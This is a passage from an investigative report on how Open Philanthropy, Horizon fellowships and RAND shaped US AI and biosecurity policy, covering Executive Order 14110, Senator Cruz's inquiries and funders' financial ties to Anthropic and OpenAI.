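Outside bodies other than Horizon also paid for AI staff. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described six new fellows from the AAAS, which has placed scientists in government for 50 years. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the fellows' funding. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals supplied the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon. Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, each took one of the six.

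Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, had proposed the programme and asked friends at the companies to contribute. The AAAS said that the companies had no say over who became a fellow or where the fellows worked. Stretton objected to this arrangement too, comparing it to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee.

The financial objection is stronger against the AAAS group, because five of its funders sell AI products or the chips they run on and had an obvious stake in AI legislation. But the group may have satisfied the Senate's rule more easily than Horizon's first fellows did, because those companies supplied only about a third of the money. Under that rule, a company could help pay for staff who work on its own regulation, as long as enough other donors contribute. The committee's broader wording, which covers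 any outside entity that funds a fellowship, would make this harder.

TechCongress, which had sent nearly 100 technology fellows to Congress by late 2023, has tried harder to avoid the problem. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman provided its first funding, but by late 2023 it had refused corporate donations for two years and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford Foundations. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that he saw it as a red flag if an applicant wanted to work only on AI.

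Stretton's objection could also apply to TechCongress, since foundations such as Ford have views on technology policy too. It applies less strongly there, because a generalist might spend the year on privacy or broadband. Horizon recruits specialists in AI and biotechnology, two of the subjects its first donor cared about most, so its fellows are much more likely to work on something that donor wants to change.

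Stretton's own organisation, POGO, showed that stricter rules are workable when it ran a congressional fellowship in 2018 and 2019. It published each fellow's stipend and required fellows to agree not to work on issues that would benefit POGO. The same promise would be difficult for a biosecurity fellowship whose main donor wants better biosecurity, because fellows would have to avoid the subject they were hired to work on. Disclosing the donors and each fellow's duties would be easier and would answer most of Skaggs's complaint.

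### Horizon's growth

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has grown quickly since Politico's investigation. It said in a job advertisement that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy, and was training and placing another 35 in 2026. It pays junior fellows $78,000 a year, fellows $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

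In late 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This split makes it hard to portray Horizon as partisan. It is weaker evidence against the charge that Horizon promotes a cause, because a donor worried about pandemics or AI would want both parties to take the danger seriously.

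Someone close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows held a wide range of views and that some were sceptical of effective altruism. Some had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon said that its fellows and many donors "span the ideological spectrum" and that host organisations alone decided what the fellows worked on.

The Examiner found the Bureau of Industry and Security fellow in a profile that Horizon published. The fellow, a data scientist, had researched "export controls and their ability to mitigate converged AI and bio risks", and afterwards received an offer to continue working in government. OPM's guidance says that agencies should not offer permanent jobs to people on loan under the Personnel Act, or use the programme to help them change careers. The Examiner did not say which legal arrangement the fellow was under, who made the offer or whether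 the job was permanent, so the offer may not have breached the guidance. But Horizon wants its fellows to build careers in government, which fits poorly with a law meant for temporary loans.

Biosecurity fellows can also work at other organisations funded by the same donor. Georgetown University's *Alumni Profiles* describes a graduate of its master's programme on biological threats who was to begin a Horizon fellowship at the Council on Strategic Risks, another Good Ventures grantee, and then move to the executive branch. A fellow on this route might spend the first months among colleagues who shared the funder's priorities before entering government.

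### Senator Cruz's letters and the Buchanan documents

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the complaint in July 2024. He announced letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation in the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) covered the letters as part of a wider concern about who was influencing President Biden's AI policy.

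Cruz noted that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days of Biden's executive order on AI, yet had hired only 150 people for AI roles. He suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the work. In the letter to the National Science Foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published in full, he asked for the name, duties and written agreement of each borrowed staff member and gave the agency two weeks to reply.

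Cruz was right that disclosure was poor, since agencies do not have to send their agreements to OPM. His evidence of influence was weaker. He cited Bordelon's article for the claim that fellows were serving their funders, and a New York Post story for the claim that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. He concluded that large AI companies were shaping policy from inside the government, although Moskovitz's money came through a foundation. His letter did not mention biosecurity or identify any rule that a fellow had changed.

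The most detailed documents to emerge concern Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown academic who became one of Biden's AI advisers. The Washington Examiner obtained records of his move to the White House under the Personnel Act through a freedom of information request, and described them in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Jason Matheny, then a White House official, had recruited Buchanan from CSET, which Matheny had founded with money from Open Philanthropy.

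Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month, so his case differs from that of a fellow whose salary comes from Horizon. It is better evidence of a professional network, since Matheny hired a former colleague whose work he knew.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he scrupulously obeyed the law and the ethics rules, and that his only superiors were Biden and senior White House staff. He noted that President Trump had also used the Act to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that ties to CSET did not mean its donors had dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan's best-known work in government was on restricting exports of advanced chips to China, not on biological weapons.

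### Whether a fellow changed a biosecurity provision

None of these reports or documents identifies a biosecurity provision that a Horizon fellow wrote, changed or blocked. Young's fellow supported a senator on a biotechnology commission, and the fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security did research. Either could have affected policy, but nobody has published a memo, an email or a draft showing that either did. The Examiner also asked whether a fellow had helped with Senator Jim Banks's chip export bill, which was not about biosecurity. His office did not respond.

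The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the Senate's public forms list a fellow's pay and hours but not the text they worked on, and the House had no forms when Stretton testified. There is sometimes better evidence about other fellowships. Stretton found that a senator had publicly thanked a fellow from Sandia National Laboratories, which was paying the fellow's salary, for work on a 2016 energy bill, but he could not tell whether the fellow had worked on the parts that affected Sandia.

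To show that a fellow changed a biosecurity provision, an investigator would need drafts from before and after the fellow's involvement, and some reason to think the office would not have made the change anyway. If Young supported the measure before the fellow arrived, for example, the fellow probably helped with the details more than the direction. The Bureau of Industry and Security is a more promising place to look, because the freedom of information law that produced the Buchanan documents covers federal agencies but not Congress.

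## RAND's part in the 2023 executive order and the inquiries that followed

Nobody has publicly traced a biosecurity rule to a Horizon fellow, but RAND acknowledges that its researchers advised on one of the main US policies on AI and biology, Executive Order 14110. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and Open Philanthropy made RAND three large gifts that year. The dispute is over how much of the order the researchers wrote, whether the gifts affected their advice, and whether the people they advised knew about the money.

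### From the April proposal to the September hearing

Open Philanthropy made the first of the three gifts in April 2023. That month Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, was circulating a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. On 19 April he emailed it to several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar established. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Alstott said he had already shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the plan and his connection with it off the public internet.

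RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted discretion because the plan was not yet final. People often keep drafts private for that reason, but Alstott was already using this one to persuade people who help write laws.

The gift probably did not prompt the plan. A proposal that had reached 40 staff by 19 April had probably taken weeks to prepare, and Alstott had worked on these subjects for years. He had managed research on AI and biosecurity for the US intelligence agencies before advising the Biden White House on technology and national security. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had also spoken to Congress about AI before the gift, testifying to a Senate committee on 8 March (*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny 2023).

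Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* (2025) quoted a 2017 speech in which Matheny was already urging effective altruists to work in government, or for government contractors and think tanks. He said that even "fairly junior positions" in government could carry great influence. A former Defense Department official told Fox anonymously that Matheny had since been placing people who shared his fears about AI. RAND replied that he valued a wide range of views and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service. The speech is good evidence of a selection effect, because Open Philanthropy gave money to someone who had described this strategy six years earlier. The gifts could still have allowed him to pursue it on a larger scale.

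In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) told a Senate subcommittee on 19 September that existing AI models could already help non-state groups carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. He warned that without safeguards, a lone attacker might eventually be able to kill millions. He cited no study for either claim, and the only work he cited in his written statement was earlier testimony by Matheny.

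Alstott was more cautious when senators questioned him. He said RAND was still working out the size of the current risk and had not finished comparing teams with and without chatbots, and that he could not comment on the intermediate results (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023, transcript). The study later found no advantage for the chatbot teams. This doesn't strictly contradict his testimony, since a chatbot can help an attacker without helping more than a search engine does. But senators considering new rules needed to know the difference, and his written statement did not explain it.

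Dewey Murdick, another witness, disagreed with Alstott about the main danger. Murdick ran CSET, which like RAND had received large grants from Open Philanthropy. He told the senators that the information barrier to biological weapons was "already extremely low" and that other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, probably deserved higher priority. Alstott thought information had been the last barrier and that AI would continue to lower it. Both men supported DNA screening, so their disagreement mattered more for AI rules than for biosecurity rules.

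Bordelon reported that Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". According to the transcript, Romney had already called himself more terrified than hopeful about AI before any witness spoke, and the subcommittee's chair, Maggie Hassan, had raised the danger of terrorists using AI in her opening remarks. The senators were therefore alarmed before Alstott testified, but he may have had more influence on what they thought should be done. Romney said he understood about half of the witnesses' recommendations and doubted that senators could draft such a law themselves, a position that leaves lawmakers heavily dependent on experts who can.

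### The order's rules on biology

Biology was a small part of the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 (2023), which also covered subjects such as jobs, privacy and civil rights. Its most important biological provisions concerned reports from AI developers and the screening of synthetic DNA.

The order required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Until the department set its own criteria, the reporting rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. These specialised models need much less computing than general chatbots, so the higher threshold would have missed most of them.

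Developers also had to report any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, obtain or use biological weapons. They did not have to run such tests while the government was still writing its testing guidelines, so a company that had run none would at first have had nothing to report.

In DNA screening, a supplier of synthetic genetic material compares each customer's order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. The executive order gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework for this screening. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had another 180 days to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. Buyers without federal money could still use suppliers that did no screening.

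The order also required the Department of Homeland Security to consult AI companies, academics and outside testers, then assess how AI could help people make biological and other weapons. The Defense Department had to pay the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how AI could increase or reduce biological risks. Officials evidently did not consider Alstott's testimony, or any other single assessment, conclusive.

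President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended its instruction to collect reports from developers. The White House science office had already published its DNA screening framework, and in May 2025 Trump told the office to revise or replace it. His administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's Commerce Department had set up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2026, Congress approved up to $10 million to expand the center, according to Fortune (2026).

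In June 2026, Trump returned to part of the policy he had abandoned, signing an order that created voluntary tests of advanced models before their release (X-Risk Daily, *Trump signs executive order establishing voluntary pre-deployment evaluations for frontier AI models*, 2026). The tests were aimed at cyberattacks, not biological weapons. His decision suggests that government interest in testing models did not depend on RAND's advice to Biden, although AI had also become much more capable by then.

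### RAND's drafting role

In December 2023 Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had played a key part in writing Biden's order. According to a summary of his article by the news site Best of AI, Matheny, Alstott and other RAND staff had helped to draft the reporting requirements and other parts of the order. The summary listed an AI researcher and a recording as the sources for this account. Senator Ted Cruz later cited Bordelon's article for the claim that Alstott and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, which contains the reporting requirements and the rules on DNA screening.

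It is less clear which sentences in the order came from RAND. The published accounts specifically mention the reporting requirements but do not identify RAND as the author of the DNA provisions or the lower threshold for biological models. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) went further, stating that RAND's work had included drafting the final documents, but it was summarising Politico and so is not independent evidence.

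RAND described its role more modestly. Hiday told Politico that RAND conducts research on important topics and shares its expertise with policymakers. In 2025 a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it. Cruz wrote that Matheny had openly admitted, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND was helping to draft it. These accounts could both be true, since Matheny may have been describing his staff's work rather than his own. The Best of AI summary is harder to reconcile with RAND's statement because it includes Matheny among those who helped draft the order.

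The AI researcher who spoke to Politico was more concerned about who proposed the ideas than about who wrote the text. Liberty Nation, a conservative news site, quoted the researcher's view that helping an administration carry out its own priorities would be technical assistance, but that RAND had become an "influence operation" by acting as the "initial recommender for key provisions". Cruz, by contrast, treated initial recommendations as the lesser role, and accused RAND of trying to minimise its part by admitting only to those.

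The researcher's distinction is useful, but proposing a policy is a normal part of a think tank's work. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* says openly that the organisation seeks to "inform and influence" solutions to policy problems. A first proposal is more worrying if the people receiving it don't know about a relevant interest behind it, or have no other source of advice.

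*The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023) reports that Bordelon had obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees raised concerns about its AI work. Some feared that, since taking Open Philanthropy's money, RAND had become a way to get effective altruism's ideas into policy. Staff know their employer's priorities better than outsiders do, and they had little to gain by criticising one of its funders. But the concerns of some employees don't establish that a donor changed any recommendation.

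Bordelon told Schreckinger in an interview that, as he understood it, Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions to its funding beyond naming the area it wanted people to work on. He did not claim that it had dictated RAND's advice. He thought the harm came from the amount of money, which was hard to refuse and made doubters in Washington reluctant to speak publicly. Think tanks, he said, then repeated the same concerns until they became "an echo chamber". He also said that moving from the White House to a think tank, as Matheny and Alstott had done, was not necessarily unusual. He was more concerned about their connection to an ideological movement with close ties to the top AI companies.

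### RAND's conflict-of-interest rules

Hiday pointed to RAND's strict guidelines on funders and said that the gifts did not affect its recommendations about AI. RAND's *Research Integrity* lists the main safeguards, including staff training, conflict-of-interest checks on projects, mandatory disclosure and a review of research before publication.

In *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation*, RAND says that its findings are based on data and evidence, so they do not necessarily reflect donors' preferences. It also says that philanthropic gifts help it "take the long view" and tackle controversial topics. RAND therefore accepts that donations affect what it can study but denies that they determine its conclusions.

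RAND's promise to disclose its funders covered only published research. Alstott had said that his April plan was not a RAND report. His testimony, which a footnote described as "not a research publication", did not mention Open Philanthropy. The promise would not have covered confidential drafts for officials either. RAND could therefore have followed its publication rules without telling the people it advised about the gifts.

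### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, a day before Bordelon's article on the order appeared, six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about the new AI Safety Institute. The three Republicans and three Democrats included the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023) presented the letter as a call for care in funding research. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) described it as a request for details of how the institute would award money and oversee its work.

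One of the lawmakers' two complaints was about the quality of AI safety research. They thought researchers often cited one another instead of outside evidence, and they wrote that groups in the field "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". In footnote 11 they named RAND's October 2023 report on biological attacks as an example of research without robust review.

This criticism was partly fair. The report had gone through RAND's own review but not academic peer review, and RAND published it before making the comparison with internet-only teams. The self-reference the lawmakers complained about resembles the pattern 1a3orn found in the GovAI paper's citations.

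The other complaint was about undisclosed awards. In Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023), Heather Vaughan, a spokesperson for Lucas, said NIST staff had told committee staff on 2 November, three days after Biden signed the order, of a plan to fund AI safety research at two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. She said NIST did not mention the plan at a public meeting about the institute on 17 November or in a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

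The letter did not identify the two groups or discuss RAND's donors. Two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, told Politico that RAND was one of the groups. Both said committee members and staff were worried about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was involved, and RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership. One of the two sources worked for a company that might have to follow the institute's standards, so their account calls for some caution.

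NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. The lawmakers had good reason to object to awards without competition, whoever received them. The footnote shows that leaders of both parties doubted one of RAND's reports, but the lawmakers did not find that Open Philanthropy had influenced RAND.

### Senator Cruz's letter to RAND

Cruz questioned RAND directly in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He wrote that RAND apparently had an "outsized role" in drafting the order. He asked RAND to explain that role in detail and to name everyone there who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. He also asked which staff RAND had hired from the government since the order, and which had received pay for their RAND work from another organisation. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds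 Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists two further requests, one about federal money for work on AI or misinformation and one for a list of meetings. Cruz gave RAND two weeks to answer. Neither he nor RAND appears to have published a reply.

The questions about drafting and outside pay were good. Horizon had placed fellows at RAND, and Cruz noted that Matheny sat on Horizon's board and was a trustee at Anthropic. The public still does not know who paid the people advising on the order, and a full answer could have established this.

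Cruz's wider argument was much weaker than these questions. Writing less than two months before the presidential election, he described the order as a plan to censor Americans and attacked the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris, by name. He referred to "woke AI 'safety' standards" and devoted much of the letter to RAND's earlier research on misinformation. The order did touch on online speech, since Section 4 asked for a report on ways to label and detect AI-generated content. But the reporting duties that RAND reportedly helped draft concerned computing power, security and dangerous capabilities. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He did not mention biological weapons in his argument, even though two of Alstott's six recommendations concerned synthetic DNA.

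### The six recommendations and the order

Cruz's most specific claim was that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate in September 2023. The table compares the recommendations with the order.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who is using them for very large computations | Required reports on each cluster's location and capacity; called for rules on foreign customers only; set no security standard | Partial |
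| Make developers of the most powerful models protect them from theft | Required developers to report their security measures, but not to meet a standard | Partial |
| Require independent safety assessments before and during training and before release, with power to hold back unsafe models | Required developers to report their own test results; gave nobody power to stop a release | Slight |
| Create a safe harbour where companies and government can share safety problems | Created no such arrangement in its provisions on AI safety and security | None |
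| Make suppliers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that produce it, check their customers | Called for a framework that included customer checks, enforced through federal research funding | Partial |
| Require screening of all synthetic genetic material above a set length | Called for screening in the same framework, with no set length and the same limit on enforcement | Partial |

The order dealt with five of the six subjects but did not adopt any recommendation in full. Its threshold for reporting computing clusters was looser than the one Alstott suggested. His example was 10,000 advanced chips, but a cluster would have needed tens of thousands of the best chips of 2023 to reach the order's threshold. The order did not include the licensing system he promoted in April.

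These differences don't prove that officials rejected RAND's advice. Even if they agreed with everything Alstott proposed, they might still have produced a weaker order, because a president can tell agencies to use powers they already have but needs Congress to create most new ones. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national security, for the reporting duties, and on emergency powers for the rules on foreign customers.

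The closest match is the figure of 10^26 operations, which Alstott suggested in September as the threshold for security rules and the order used six weeks later for reporting. The exact match suggests a common source. RAND may have given the number to the White House, or Alstott may have heard it from officials who were already considering it. The lower threshold for biological models, one of the order's most distinctive rules on biology, does not appear in his testimony.

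### Expert advice and undue influence

Governments regularly ask outside specialists to help with technical rules, and RAND is an obvious choice because it runs four federally funded research centres on national and homeland security. At the September hearing, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, said the government had far too few experts in AI and biosecurity. He and Alstott had both recently left government jobs. If the White House asked RAND for a draft, considered other advice and revised the draft, RAND's work was ordinary consultation, even if much of its wording survived.

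No published document shows that Open Philanthropy suggested or approved provisions of the order, or that RAND changed its advice to please the funder. Alstott and Matheny already wanted much of what the funder wanted, but the gifts could still have paid for more staff, research and time to advise officials. RAND might then have had more influence than equally qualified experts with less money and different priorities.

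The timing of the gifts proves little. One came in the month Biden signed the order, and Open Philanthropy says Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking on AI governance, recommended it as a continuation of its April support. A later gift went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which Alstott directed, according to Cruz's letter. Money that arrived after the order cannot have paid for the drafting. The hope of further gifts could have affected RAND's staff beforehand, but that would be true of almost any organisation with a regular donor.

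The case that RAND should have been more open is stronger. It could have told officials and senators about the gifts whenever it advised them on AI or biosecurity, and Alstott could have published his licensing plan once it was finished. Neither step would have made the advice less useful. With that information, senators could have asked how the gifts related to his recommendations, and opponents of licensing could have answered him in public.

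RAND's drafts and the White House's replies would settle much of the remaining dispute. If officials first asked for reporting rules and a threshold for biological models, RAND was mainly helping them carry out their own plans. If both ideas first appeared in a RAND draft, investigators would still need to find out whether a donor had any part in them. The public cannot request Biden's presidential records until 2030, but it can already file freedom of information requests with the Commerce Department and the White House science office, which both had a part in the order's rules on AI and biology.

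## Who stood to gain financially from AI rules

Some funders of research on AI and biological weapons also had personal or financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which new AI rules would affect. Critics say these ties created a motive to fund frightening research on biological weapons. They argue that Open Philanthropy's main donor owned part of an AI company, that such research would help win strict rules, and that those rules would shield the company from competitors. The ties are well documented, but the evidence for the rest of the argument is thin. Opponents of AI rules also have money at stake, often more directly.

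### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Bordelon described most of the ties in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Other details in the table come from Open Philanthropy (2017), Anthropic, Mathews and Goldman's *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (2025), and Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), which quotes a New York Times article at length.

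| Tie | Began | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI | March 2017 | Ended; it covered three years |
| Holden Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board | 2017 | Ended in 2021 |
| Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, from a $124 million funding round | 2021 | Moved to a nonprofit in early 2025 |
| Moskovitz's role as a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board | Date not public | Ended |
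| Luke Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board | By October 2023 | Ended in May 2024 |
| Jason Matheny's seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2023 | Ended in December 2023 |
| Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president | Engaged by March 2017 | Continues; he joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025 |

The $30 million was a grant, so Open Philanthropy got no shares in OpenAI, but it did get a say in how OpenAI was run. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other board member. In 2016, OpenAI's Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to the Times.

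The ties to Anthropic matter more, and they overlapped most in autumn 2023. Muehlhauser was then one of Anthropic's four directors, and in October he recommended another Open Philanthropy gift to RAND. Matheny, who decided how to spend it, had become an Anthropic trustee. His researchers were advising on the executive order at the time.

Neither man is known to have owned Anthropic shares. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's position for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". Anthropic uses the same phrase for all five trustees, whose main power is to choose some of the company's directors, eventually a majority. But both men had accepted some responsibility for a company that the order would regulate, which can be a conflict of interest even without owning shares.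 Anthropic said Matheny left the trust to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. He left nine months before Senator Cruz raised his trusteeship in the September 2024 letter to RAND.

New ties have replaced some of the old ones. Richard Fontaine joined Anthropic's trust. He heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that has received several Open Philanthropy grants. Karnofsky works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a similar move by another senior researcher.

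The Future Fund, like Open Philanthropy, was a biosecurity funder with a connection to Anthropic. FTX, the exchange behind the fund, had invested $500 million in Anthropic. After FTX went bankrupt, its stake sold for $884 million in 2024, and the money went towards repaying customers.

### The private-gain argument

Moskovitz owned Anthropic shares from 2021 until early 2025, so he had a financial interest during the 2023 experiments, the Senate hearings and the drafting of the executive order. The Washington Examiner put the stake's value at roughly $500 million when he gave it up. At the $60 billion valuation investors gave Anthropic in January 2025, that would have been about 0.8 percent of the company.

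That is a lot of money, but it was a small part of Moskovitz's fortune, which Bordelon put at nearly $19 billion in 2023. That year Moskovitz pledged that any returns from Anthropic would go "entirely" to his and Cari Tuna's philanthropic work. The transfer made that pledge much harder to break, because a nonprofit can't simply hand its assets back to a donor. Levine, speaking for the couple, said they made the transfer so they would not personally profit from selling the stock. He declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check what it does with the money.

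Karnofsky's household had a more personal interest, since his wife co-founded Anthropic. He was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy in 2023. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, but the remaining fifth could still be worth a great deal. Open Philanthropy credits other staff with the gifts to RAND. It has not said on its grant pages whether Karnofsky approved them or recused himself.

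Critics also argued that strict rules would have made Anthropic more valuable. They mainly had licensing in mind, under which a company would need the government's permission to work on advanced AI. Deborah Raji told Bordelon that only some companies would be able to comply, which would entrench existing monopolies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the 2022 White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, also thought that limits on who may do "risky" work would favour today's leaders. Levine, however, argued that rules for the most powerful models would put costs on companies with vast resources and give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems.

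Both could be right about different companies. If a licence cost $20 million a year, a company with $2 billion in revenue would spend 1 percent of it on the fee, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it. If the rule covered only the most powerful models, the start-up would pay nothing as long as it built smaller ones, as Levine said. But it would have to pay once it tried to catch up with Anthropic. An investor in Anthropic would care most about rivals like that, so the critics have the stronger argument here.

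Moskovitz held shares in Anthropic, not OpenAI, and Anthropic did not obviously want licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

The government also did not adopt a licensing system in 2023. Biden's order required reports, which are much less of a burden than waiting for permission. Its DNA screening rules put the work on suppliers and their customers, and its lower threshold for biological models would mostly have affected specialised developers, whose products do not compete much with general chatbots. None of these biological provisions seems likely to have raised Anthropic's share price.

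President Trump then revoked the order in January 2025, but Anthropic's value still soared. When the company went public in November 2026, it raised more than $80 billion, more than the whole company had been worth in January 2025. These gains did not depend on stricter rules, though such rules might still have helped shareholders.

The last step in the argument is that research on biological weapons would help get the rules adopted. This has some support, since RAND's Jeff Alstott promoted licensing and warned senators about AI-assisted pandemics in the same year. But Open Philanthropy began supporting the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2016, five years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so the investment cannot explain why Open Philanthropy took up biosecurity. The investment might have made people slower to change their minds later.

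Some of the results also did not help the case for regulation. In January 2024, while Moskovitz still owned his shares, RAND published its finding that chatbots gave planning teams no measurable advantage. An Open Philanthropy employee later posted a list of staff and grantees who had publicly criticised the leading AI companies, though two people on it turned out not to be grantees.

Even if all three steps were correct, they would show only that someone could have profited. Critics would still need evidence that the prospect of profit affected a grant, a study or a piece of advice, and nobody has published an email or grant document that shows this. Moskovitz said he invested in Anthropic for the same reason he made his grants, to make advanced AI safer. His financial interest and his beliefs therefore favored the same actions, so his public conduct cannot fully show which one motivated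 him.

### The funder's conflict-of-interest policy

Open Philanthropy published a summary of its internal conflict-of-interest policy, which covered perceived conflicts as well as actual ones. In the summary, it acknowledged that many staff had close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants.

Staff who investigated grants had to keep a list of their relevant financial interests and relationships, including those with relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then decided which conflicts were serious and what to do about them. An investigator might have to tell the people approving the grant about the conflict, accept an independent reviewer or withdraw from the case. Withdrawal was not automatic, and the decision depended partly on whether anyone else was available to do the review, which could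 matter a good deal in a field with few specialists.

Staff could not trade in companies on a restricted list or trade on confidential information. The summary does not name the companies or explain whether employees could keep shares bought earlier, leaving the details to separate internal policies. It does not discuss the investments of Moskovitz and Tuna, who supplied most of the money.

The examples in the summary mostly concern people who might benefit directly, such as an employee whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. Anthropic did not receive the RAND gifts, and a grant to RAND could affect it only indirectly, through advice that changed the law. The policy was broad enough to cover indirect interests, since investigators had to list any interest that might create a conflict, but readers cannot tell whether anyone applied it that way.

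Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy published its staff's relationships with people at grantees by default. On its page about the OpenAI grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, and that her brother Dario, then an OpenAI researcher, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It ended the default partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. That is a fair reason not to publish friendships, but a weaker reason to withhold whether someone stepped aside from a grant, because the funder could publish that without describing the relationship.

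### The interests of people who oppose AI rules

In 2024 Bordelon reported in Politico that IBM and Meta were leading a lobbying campaign against strict AI rules. Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch and some smaller AI companies also took part. They argued that AI was more of a business opportunity than a threat to humanity, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

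The same three-step argument applies to Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, and its first two steps are stronger for them. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, and strict liability for open models could have made doing so very risky. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train large models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups. All three could lose money directly from rules that slowed training or restricted open models, and none had pledged to give charities the money they would save by avoiding such rules.

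The campaign coincided with a change of mood in Congress. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once described himself as "freaked out" by advanced AI, said he would need to know exactly what harm a law was meant to prevent. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, called licensing "the wrong path". Senator Todd Young thought people became more comfortable with the government's existing steps as they learned more about the models. Young had employed a Horizon biosecurity fellow, so a foundation-funded adviser evidently did not commit him to stricter rules.

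Proving that lobbying caused this change is no easier than proving that Open Philanthropy's grants caused the earlier alarm. A lawmaker could have become more sceptical because of Meta's lobbyists, because of the RAND and OpenAI studies of January 2024, or because nothing terrible had happened.

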